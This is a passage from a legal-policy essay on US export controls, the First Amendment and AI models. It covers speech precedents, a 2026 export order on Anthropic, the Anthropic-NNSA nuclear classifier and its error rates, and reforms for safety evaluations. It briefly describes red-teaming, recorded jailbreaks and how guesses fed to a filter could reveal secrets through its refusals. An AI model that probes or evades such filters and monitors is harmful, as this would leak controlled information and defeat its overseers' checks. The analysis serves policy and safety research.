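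The Sixth Circuit's decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to publish encryption programs connected with his teaching. A trial judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning mainly that people export such code to transfer a function, not to communicate ideas. The appeals court reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because it is a way to exchange ideas about programming. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. Because the rules had changed, it sent the case back without deciding whether the licence requirement was valid. *Junger* is therefore good authority that code can be speech, but not that requiring a licence to export it is unconstitutional.

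### Files for printing guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted instructions for 3D-printing gun parts online. In 2013 DDTC warned that posting them might be an export that needed its approval, and the company took the files down. The company later sued, calling the approval requirement an unconstitutional prior restraint.

A trial judge refused a preliminary injunction, and the Fifth Circuit affirmed in 2016. According to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage, the company had shown irreparable harm, but not that the balance of harms and the public interest favoured an injunction. If the government later won, nobody could retrieve files that were already online. The majority did not decide whether the ITAR violated the First Amendment. One judge dissented, arguing that the rules restricted speech because of its content and probably failed the strict test for such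 laws.

The State Department settled in 2018 and agreed to let the company publish. A group of states then sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the arrangement. He ruled the following year that the department had not followed the required administrative procedures, so his decision did not depend on the First Amendment either. In 2020 the government moved control of many such files to the EAR. The Ninth Circuit allowed the transfer in 2021 because Congress had barred courts from reviewing it.

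This history should worry a developer that wants to post a model's weights. As with the files, nobody can recall the weights once they are posted. If the government ordered a developer not to post its weights, a judge might leave the order in place for years without ever deciding whether the developer had a right to publish.

### Expert advice to designated groups

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping particular foreign recipients, even when the help was peaceful. The statute makes it a crime to give "material support", including training and expert advice, to groups the government has designated as foreign terrorist organisations. The plaintiffs wanted to teach two such groups, one Kurdish and one Tamil, how to use international law and petition the United Nations. They sued before anyone had charged them with a crime.

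The Court upheld the ban on that teaching by six votes to three. It applied a demanding test because it accepted that the statute restricted speech based on its content, but it deferred to Congress and the executive on the danger. It reasoned that even peaceful help could free a group's resources for violence or make the group look legitimate. People could still say what they liked about the groups, as long as they did so independently.

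The government could argue from this case that if it can ban lessons in petitioning the United Nations, it can presumably require a licence for lessons in making a weapon sight. But the statute applies only to designated groups, and a defendant must know that the group has been designated or that it engages in terrorism. An engineer in São Paulo who asks a chatbot about a sensor has not been designated, and the company does not know who the engineer is. The case would support a rule against knowingly serving named foreign weapons programmes much better than a rule against serving foreigners in general.

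*Humanitarian Law Project* also makes the reasoning in *Mak* harder to defend. If a ban on expert advice restricts speech because of its content, a rule that depends on whether an answer explains how to make a listed sensor seems to do the same. The government might still meet the stricter test when the information is dangerous and the recipient is known.

### Is a chatbot's reply publication or assistance?

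These cases suggest a rough constitutional line between publishing information and helping a particular recipient use it. The table compares a chatbot's reply and posted model weights with a clear example from each side of that line.

| | Consultant to a foreign arms maker | Published textbook | Chatbot's reply | Posted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the speaker know the recipient? | Yes | No | Rarely | No |
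| Does the content fit the recipient's own problem? | Yes | No | Often | Not until someone uses the model |
| Has the speaker joined a foreign project? | Yes | No | Rarely | No |
| Can the speaker stop helping? | Yes | No | Yes | No |

A chatbot's reply resembles assistance because it goes to one person and can solve that person's specific problem, such as a fault in a listed radar. A textbook can't do that, and a human consultant who did it for a foreign arms maker would need a licence.

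But speech does not become unprotected assistance just because it is private or tailored to the listener. Olson's engineer was talking privately with friends and presumably answering their questions. The engineer differed from Edler in not having joined a foreign effort to develop weapons technology. A company that offers the same chatbot to everybody usually has not joined one either. When its chatbot answers a general question about sensors, the company is closer to a lecturer taking questions from an audience that happens to include foreigners.

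The best test is probably what the company knows. Suppose a user says they work for a foreign missile manufacturer and asks for help with its guidance sensor. The company's position is much like Edler's if it sees this and lets the conversation continue, or if it has sold the manufacturer a service for that purpose. But it is hard to call the reply a joint enterprise if nobody at the company knows about the conversation.

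There are two reasonable objections to this. It may reward a company for not checking who is asking, though the doctrine of wilful blindness limits this problem. An answer is also equally useful to a weapons programme whether or not the company knows who is asking. The second objection is weaker, because a good textbook can also help a weapons programme, and Olson still thought that the government could not normally require its author to get a licence.

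### Whose speech is it?

A developer can use these precedents only if a model's answer involves somebody's First Amendment rights. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) argues that it involves both Americans' right to receive information, whatever its source, and the rights of developers, who exercise editorial control when they choose training data and set a model's guardrails.

The law professor Peter Salib argues that a model's answers are not themselves protected speech. He says an answer is not the speech of the person who asked the question, just as a human's answer would not be, and it is not the developer's speech, just as a child's speech is not its parents'. He still thinks the First Amendment gives some protection to tools that help people speak and listen. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a similar position. Mark and Scher suggest that courts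 will protect text a person produces by using a model as a tool, even if the model distorts what the person meant.

The right to receive information is a weak argument against export controls, though it is a strong one in most disputes about AI. Olson thought that foreign enterprises making or using arms abroad generally had no constitutional right to receive information from Americans. Export law leaves Americans in the United States free to read the same AI answers. A foreign student in Ohio has a stronger claim to a right to read them, because the Constitution protects foreigners living in the country. The Atomic Energy Act also restricts what Americans may tell one another, so an American user could invoke the right much more directly against that Act.

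A developer challenging export controls would therefore have to rely mainly on its own rights as a speaker. *Bernstein* would help, since the judges held that a speaker has an interest in reaching foreign listeners. But Bernstein had written Snuffle himself. If a company's model composes an unpublished production method that no employee has read, the company will struggle to describe the method as something it wanted to say. Its better argument is that requiring a license for every possible answer would also suppress a vast amount of harmless information.

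### Are weights speech?

If model weights are speech, posting them is ordinary publication, because the developer is addressing the public rather than helping with a particular person's project. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights mostly are not speech, because people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly give instructions to a machine.

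Mark and Scher agree. They think courts would probably protect the algorithms used to train and run models, which engineers write and discuss, but not the weights, which nobody discusses number by number. They liken weights to object code, which they say the *Bernstein* court refused to treat as speech. The court left that question open because it had no evidence on how cryptographers used object code, so the comparison is reasonable but does not settle whether the First Amendment protects weights.

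On the opposite view, which a Lawfare article presents as contestable, language models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to be "pure speech" themselves. Any law restricting them because of their content would then face strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test to pass. This argument seems too broad, because a device for producing speech isn't necessarily speech, and making typewriters doesn't make a company the publisher of what its customers write.

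The evidence in *Bernstein* suggests a more useful test, which is how people in the field use the item. Snuffle was less than four printed pages long and could not encrypt anything until someone added a missing component. Bernstein wrote it partly to show that one of the government's distinctions between controlled and uncontrolled software was absurd. The case for protecting a ready-to-run commercial model with billions of weights is much weaker. A researcher who releases a small altered model to show that a safeguard fails could bring evidence much more like Bernstein's.

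The government's reason for restricting weights matters even if weights are not speech. Officials who restrict a model because it can break into computers are mainly controlling what it does, but if they restrict it because it can explain a published theory of sensor design, they are using the model to control information. Salib compares rules on tools that facilitate speech to rules on loudspeakers, which get a more lenient test. A limit on a loudspeaker's volume deserves that leniency, but a ban on loudspeakers that might announce certain facts probably doesn't.

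### What a licensing system needs

Even when the government may require permission to speak, it must use fair procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that any restraint before a court rules must be brief and fixed in length, that the court must decide promptly, and that the censor must go to court and prove its case. Judges disagree about whether that last requirement applies to every licensing system. Other decisions require definite standards for granting permission, because an official with unlimited discretion can punish unpopular speakers without admitting it.

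In *Bernstein*, the Ninth Circuit found that the EAR's encryption rules lacked adequate standards, firm deadlines and judicial review. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export might be inconsistent with national security and foreign policy interests. They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but no deadline applied after a referral. Internal appeals only had to be decided "within a reasonable time", and the regulations ruled out judicial review of the final decision.

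The current regimes have much the same weaknesses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS's decisions from the general statute that lets people challenge federal agencies in court, though a court may still hear a constitutional claim. Under the ITAR, the State Department may deny or revoke a licence on grounds of world peace, national security or foreign policy, or if doing so is "otherwise advisable". That last phrase gives an applicant almost no basis for contesting a decision. Congress has also barred courts from reviewing the department's decision to put an item on the Munitions List.

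Broad standards are easier to defend for hardware. Officials deciding whether to sell a missile abroad must weigh alliances and secret intelligence that no regulation could list in advance, and the missile is not speech. But both regimes use broadly the same process for a missile and for an explanation of how one works.

Licensing would not be workable for chatbots even if decisions were faster. Because a company can't describe an answer its model has not yet written, it would have to seek a licence for a whole subject or the whole service. That would restrain far more speech than the controlled information. Civil or criminal penalties for particular answers would restrain less speech, provided that the company knew enough to be at fault.

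The Atomic Energy Act's injunction provision has better procedures, because the Attorney General must persuade a judge before anyone has to stay silent. The government must also meet a harder First Amendment test. Mark and Scher describe a ban on publishing classified research as a "classic" prior restraint, which has to pass the Pentagon Papers test. A ban might pass if it covered a working weapon design that exists nowhere in public, but almost certainly not if it covered a chatbot's summary of facts already on many websites. The Energy Department's prepublication review rule is more vulnerable than the injunction provision, at least if the department tried to enforce it against someone who had never worked with government secrets.

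### The June 2026 letter

Lutnick's order to Anthropic would do badly under the *Freedman* safeguards if they applied. It was to last "until further notice", Bloomberg reported, and Lutnick did not have to go to a judge. Just Security noted that the government had not published the order or its reasons, so other developers could not tell what Anthropic had done wrong or how to avoid the same treatment. Rozenshtein, writing on Lawfare, called it a "standardless export letter". The four House members who wrote to Lutnick also had to ask for his technical evaluations and criteria, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). When he lifted the controls, Fox Business reported, he cited BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented", a phrase that does not specify what level of risk would justify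 controls.

The government would reply that these safeguards protect speakers from censors, and that Lutnick was controlling a product because it can find flaws in software. Courts do not require film-censorship procedures for every permit that might affect a speaker. The Ninth Circuit gave the example of a building permit, which a hostile official could use to punish a newspaper that wanted a new printing plant. Building permits are so poorly suited to censorship that this risk does not justify striking down the whole permit system before any official has misused it.

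That is a good reply for an order limited to weights or cyberattack tools, but it is less convincing for this one, which named one company's models and covered every use of them, including essays and legal drafting. The shutdown also disrupted American customers such as Legion LegalTech, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that fought the encryption controls in the 1990s, argues that restrictions on models raise the same free speech concerns. It also points to the government's earlier dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and a court temporarily blocked the resulting sanctions. EFF considers those sanctions unconstitutional retaliation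 but leaves open whether the export controls were another punishment or just a misguided security measure. If a plaintiff proved that Lutnick had acted to punish Anthropic for its public position, the order would probably have violated the First Amendment even if Fable 5's weights and answers were not speech. Because the order was secret, it was hard to prove or rule out that motive.

Congress could write a better system. Mark and Scher think courts would probably accept a law requiring approval before a developer releases a powerful model, if it had adequate procedural safeguards. Earlier in June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block models that present unacceptable risks, based on a third-party assessment and with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*,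 Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system for them. A system with published thresholds, a short deadline and a prompt hearing before a judge would have a better chance of surviving if a court later decided that weights are speech. It would also require officials to explain why a model is dangerous before they could keep it off the market for long.

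## How do developers and agencies handle these rules in practice?

Developers mostly rely on filters that catch dangerous subjects, because they can't tell exactly which answers the law controls. For nuclear weapons, staff from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear arsenal, tested Anthropic's Claude models and helped the company build a filter. No comparable arrangement is publicly known for export-controlled information, and the export rules make some safety testing harder.

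### Blocking secrets without a list of them

A developer that wanted to block all Restricted Data would need to know what it includes. The Energy Department's published presumptions about what is classified are broad, and it classifies many of the detailed guides its staff use to apply them. An exact description of what is restricted would reveal a good deal about the restricted information.

A filter that blocked only true statements about a weapon could also reveal secrets, because a user could submit guesses and learn from the refusals which ones were right. A filter for nuclear secrets therefore has to block wrong answers as well as right ones, and it will block some lawful answers on the same subjects.

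The export control lists are public, but a developer still needs hours of expert work to classify an answer, and reliable facts about a recipient who may be lying. Enforcement is also difficult. A shipment or an email leaves a trail that investigators can find themselves, but Just Security points out that someone questioning a public chatbot leaves very little. An agency would depend largely on the company's logs.

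### Government testing of Claude

Anthropic and NNSA began their partnership in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) described tests in a top secret environment and quoted Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, calling such testing a "national security imperative".

The testing had to take place in a secure setting because a tester's question might contain a classified detail. Even marking an answer as correct would confirm it, which officials are not allowed to do in public.

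Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a year of red-teaming, in which NNSA staff tried to draw harmful information out of the company's models, but gives no results. Outsiders therefore don't know whether Claude ever disclosed a secret. There is good reason to withhold the results, because a positive one would show other people where to look. But the public then has to trust Anthropic and the NNSA, which both have an interest in the project's success.

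### How the nuclear classifier works

After the testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of "nuclear risk indicators", signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level it could share with the company. Anthropic then built a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.

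NNSA and Anthropic could not simply test the classifier on real examples, because NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy. Instead, Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, which checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic then made changes and repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of artificial prompts at more than 300.

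The classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms. It labelled 96.2 per cent of all 300 prompts correctly, and its dozen or so mistakes were all concerning prompts that it missed. These percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were concerning and about 80 were benign. Getting all 80 right is encouraging but not conclusive, because a classifier that wrongly flagged almost 4 per cent of benign conversations would still have about a one in 20 chance of doing the same.

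Small error rates matter because dangerous conversations are much rarer in real traffic than in the test set. If users had 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects in a month and ten were dangerous, the classifier, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, would flag about 1,000 innocent conversations along with nine or ten dangerous ones.

Anthropic found false alarms when it began running the classifier on some of its traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing current affairs. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is useful evidence that it works, though the red-teamers deliberately wrote concerning prompts, and a careful spy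 would presumably disguise the request.

The classifier's legal value is more limited than its accuracy suggests. NNSA's indicators identify worrying conversations, not Restricted Data, so a historian could ask an innocent question and receive a secret detail without being flagged. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the tool as a way to tell a scientist from a spy, but a classified answer stays classified even if the recipient means no harm. Anthropic described the classifier as an experimental addition that monitored a percentage of Claude traffic. Monitoring can help a company find misusers and close their accounts, but it can't take back information the model has already given them.

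### Is it security theatre?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, calls Anthropic's nuclear classifier a magic trick and "security theater". According to AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear*, she argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

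A model can't repeat a document it has never seen. But it may have trained on secrets that leaked online, or it could work out a secret from public material, as Charles Hansen largely did with the hydrogen bomb in 1979.

The charge that the classifier is security theatre is harder to rebut with the available evidence. Outsiders can't inspect the indicators or the test prompts, and the published figures measure how well the classifier agrees with labels that NNSA approved, not how much it would hinder a capable weapons programme.

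The partnership also depended on good relations between Anthropic and the government. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop limits on military use. He gave the agencies six months to phase it out and, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during that period. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

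It is unclear what happened to the nuclear work after that. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, has long sections on chemical and biological tests but none on nuclear ones. The company may have stopped that testing or continued it under rules that bar it from publishing even a summary.

### OpenAI, the industry forum and the weapons laboratories

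OpenAI has worked with the national laboratories too, but its best-known agreement lets the laboratories use its models. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported in January 2025 that about 15,000 laboratory scientists would get access, partly for work on securing nuclear materials and reducing the risk of nuclear war. OpenAI researchers with security clearances were to review selected uses and advise on safety. Cleared staff could be valuable to any developer, since officials can discuss a suspected secret with them if the staff also need the information for their work.

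Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading developers, so that others could build similar classifiers with NNSA. The forum now has a programme on nuclear risks. Because the subject is sensitive, the forum releases material only after expert review, according to its *AI-Nuclear Workstream*. That caution is sensible, but it makes it hard to tell whether Google or any other member has adopted the method.

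The weapons laboratories have a simpler problem with their own systems. In War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, NNSA's administrator describes a government initiative that will use AI and classified data to improve warhead designs, among other things. The laboratories can treat an entire system of that kind as secret and admit only cleared users, which a company with millions of anonymous customers can't do.

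### When safety testing needs an export licence

Export rules can obstruct efforts to prevent harm, such as testing AI models for biological weapons risks. Evaluators ask a model to design pathogen sequences and draft matching laboratory protocols, question it at length about weapon ideas, and record which jailbreaks work. Bloomfield et al. explain that the prompts, answers and reports may contain controlled information, so sharing them with a foreign colleague can be a deemed export.

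Many leading biosecurity experts are foreign, and a licence to involve them in an evaluation can take a month or more. Competition pushes companies to finish evaluations within weeks. A company can delay its product, use only American testers and perhaps get a worse evaluation, or take the legal risk of using foreign experts without a licence. Waits may be getting longer. Exporters surveyed in April 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, reported increasing delays at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

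The ITAR are stricter than the EAR about sharing biological information with foreign nationals. Under the EAR, a company can share certain biological technology without a licence with nationals of countries in the Australia Group, whose 43 members cooperate against chemical and biological proliferation. A licence exception also covers some work with foreign governments on biodefence. The ITAR's exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia don't cover controlled information about biological agents, so even an expert from a close ally needs authorisation from DDTC. Both agencies can issue authorisations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people, which would suit a permanent testing team better than a specialist hired for a week.

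OpenAI's complaint to the White House about "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" suggests that the rules do hinder testing, though the company has a commercial interest in lighter regulation. Bloomfield and colleagues cite no developer that the government has penalised for a good-faith evaluation. They also accept that the threat of liability can encourage testing.

Orders that restrict a whole model can also hinder people who are testing it for flaws. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research organisation Simula, notes that the British government's AI institute had independently tested Mythos 5. Under the June 2026 order, which was meant to reduce the danger from the model, the institute's foreign staff would have needed a licence to go on using it, even if every answer was harmless.

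### Can a language model classify exports?

If experts take too long, a model might do some of their work. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, tested this with Claude Opus 4.8 in *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*. Researchers gave the model descriptions or pictures of a few items and asked for each item's Export Control Classification Number. The model's only special setup was a tool for looking up federal regulations.

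The answers were promising. The model combined an entry on the Commerce Control List with a definition elsewhere in the EAR, converted units correctly and used general science to identify one item from a description of its parts. It recognised an Nvidia AI board from a photograph alone. It identified a controlled chipmaking machine from its name, even though a researcher had mistyped the model number.

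IAPS tested whether models could do the task at all and did not calculate an accuracy rate. Some questions gave away too much of the answer. In one response, the model noted that the figures in the description matched the thresholds in a particular entry. That match was a strong hint, and in a real manufacturer's datasheet the same figures might be buried among pages of irrelevant detail. IAPS recommends that BIS run a pilot with realistic documents, a wide range of unusual items and models from several companies.

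The paper argues that the acceptable number of errors is zero and that checking a classification takes as much work as making one, so a model saves time only if it is at least as reliable as a licensing officer. That standard is reasonable for a final decision, but a less reliable model could still help a developer choose which of a million answers an expert should read first.

Classifying chatbot answers would be harder than the task IAPS tested. The trial dealt mainly with finished items, but an answer may describe one step of a production method. The model would have to decide whether that step was "required" for a controlled function, whether anyone had published it and who was reading it. It would also need to consider the Munitions List, which the trial did not cover. Claude was good at looking up the regulations, but that would help with only part of this work.

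### What each reform would fix

The main proposals address different problems.

| Reform | Problem it would ease | Problem it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance from DDTC and BIS on model answers | Doubt about who the exporter is and when combined public facts become controlled | Mistakes by the model and false information from users |
| Priority for the most sensitive fields | Filters so broad that they cripple the product | Liability in other fields, unless the agencies also relax penalties |
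| Safe harbour for tested safeguards | The incentive not to test | Controlled answers that still get through |
| Authorisations for evaluators | Delays in testing with foreign experts | Restricted Data, which requires a clearance |
| An Energy Department review route | Doubt about whether a particular answer is secret | Secrets that nobody notices |
| Vetted access to less restricted models | Doubt about a user's identity and purpose | Export licences for vetted foreigners |

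Guidance would be the easiest to provide, since the agencies could interpret their existing rules without waiting for Congress. They had issued none when Just Security's contributors called for it. BIS's two most prominent AI measures of 2026, the letter to Anthropic and the November rule on data centres, dealt with models and chips rather than the answers that models give.

Even a short document could settle whether the company running a closed model is the exporter and give examples of answers that combine public facts. Setting priorities would also help, because a developer could then focus its experts' time on a few military technologies instead of spreading it across both control lists.

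Bloomfield and colleagues propose an EAR licence exception and a matching ITAR exemption for evaluators. Approved organisations could share test material with screened experts from low-risk countries if they kept records and accepted audits. The change would be modest and clearly useful. Bloomfield and colleagues want it to cover chemical, radiological and nuclear testing as well. However, an export exemption could not authorise anyone to share Restricted Data, so tests that involve actual weapon secrets would still have to be limited to cleared people.

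A safe harbour, which promises reduced or no penalties to companies that meet set conditions, is harder to design because a good test score doesn't prove that a company is using its filter everywhere it should. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Laboratory results alone would not have revealed this gap. Auditors would also need to check which traffic the filter covers, and the company would need to report gaps promptly to keep its protection.

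The Energy Department already reviews documents that people intend to publish, but a chatbot company doesn't plan to publish any particular answer. A better process would let the company's staff send suspicious answers through a secure channel and be told quickly what to block. Officials would not have to say whether an answer was correct. They could also ask developers to block some harmless or false material, so that an instruction to block something would not confirm a secret.

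Anthropic already relaxes some safeguards on Mythos 5.1 for people and organisations it has vetted. Biologists apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program, and in September 2026 the company planned a similar programme for cybersecurity. Vetting lets a developer offer more to a legitimate laboratory without offering it to everyone. Through vetting, the developer could also learn users' nationality and location, which export rules depend on. But Anthropic's approval doesn't replace a licence from BIS. If a vetted British biologist receives information that needs a licence, the company will find it harder to claim that it did not know the user was foreign.

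The government has begun building its own testing and access system for cyber risks. Under an executive order of June 2026, officials use secret benchmarks to decide which models have advanced cyber capabilities. They then ask participating developers to let the government examine those models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get early access. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that the order sets no criteria for choosing partners. It proposes using independent assessors from federally funded research centres and publishing criteria for partners.

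A similar system could work for nuclear weapons, where benchmarks have to be secret because the correct answers are. It would need one agency with clear responsibility, since another separate approval would add to the existing confusion. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) describes developers facing export-control threats, licensing requirements and negotiations with many agencies that sometimes disagree.

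### If a Chinese model gives the same answer

American controls achieve little if a user can get the same information from a foreign model, and they may drive customers to that model's developer. Just Security's contributors raise this objection, citing DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese companies that do not face comparable export restrictions. The objection is strong because the best open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese and only months behind the leading closed ones. Once someone has downloaded such a model, American filters and orders cannot affect what it writes.

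Under the EAR, BIS can remove or change a control on hardware or another specific item when comparable items are available abroad. But it assesses items one at a time, and a language model can produce information that falls under hundreds of control list entries. A Chinese model that writes good code or solves hard physics problems may still be unable to supply the missing step in making a particular military sensor.

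Cleared or licensed experts could answer that question by giving the same prompts to American and Chinese models and comparing the controlled details in their answers. The Law Reform Institute's published tests covered only American developers, so they can't provide the comparison. If a freely available Chinese model reliably gave the sensor method, making an American company block it would achieve little. If the Chinese model got the crucial step wrong, the American filter would still withhold information that users couldn't get from that model.

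The value of a few months' lead also depends on the circumstances. A foreign manufacturer that will produce a sensor for a decade may not mind waiting half a year for help with it. A delay could matter much more during a war, or if it gave software companies time to repair a flaw before a model could exploit it. Regulators therefore need to ask how long a control will work, as well as whether it works today.

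The existence of one foreign source is a weaker objection to withholding the most dangerous information. Several models may each give part of a method or make different mistakes, and another accurate source could help a user correct them. The objection is most persuasive for ordinary dual-use engineering, where a broad filter blocks much legitimate work and a foreign competitor will answer the same question.
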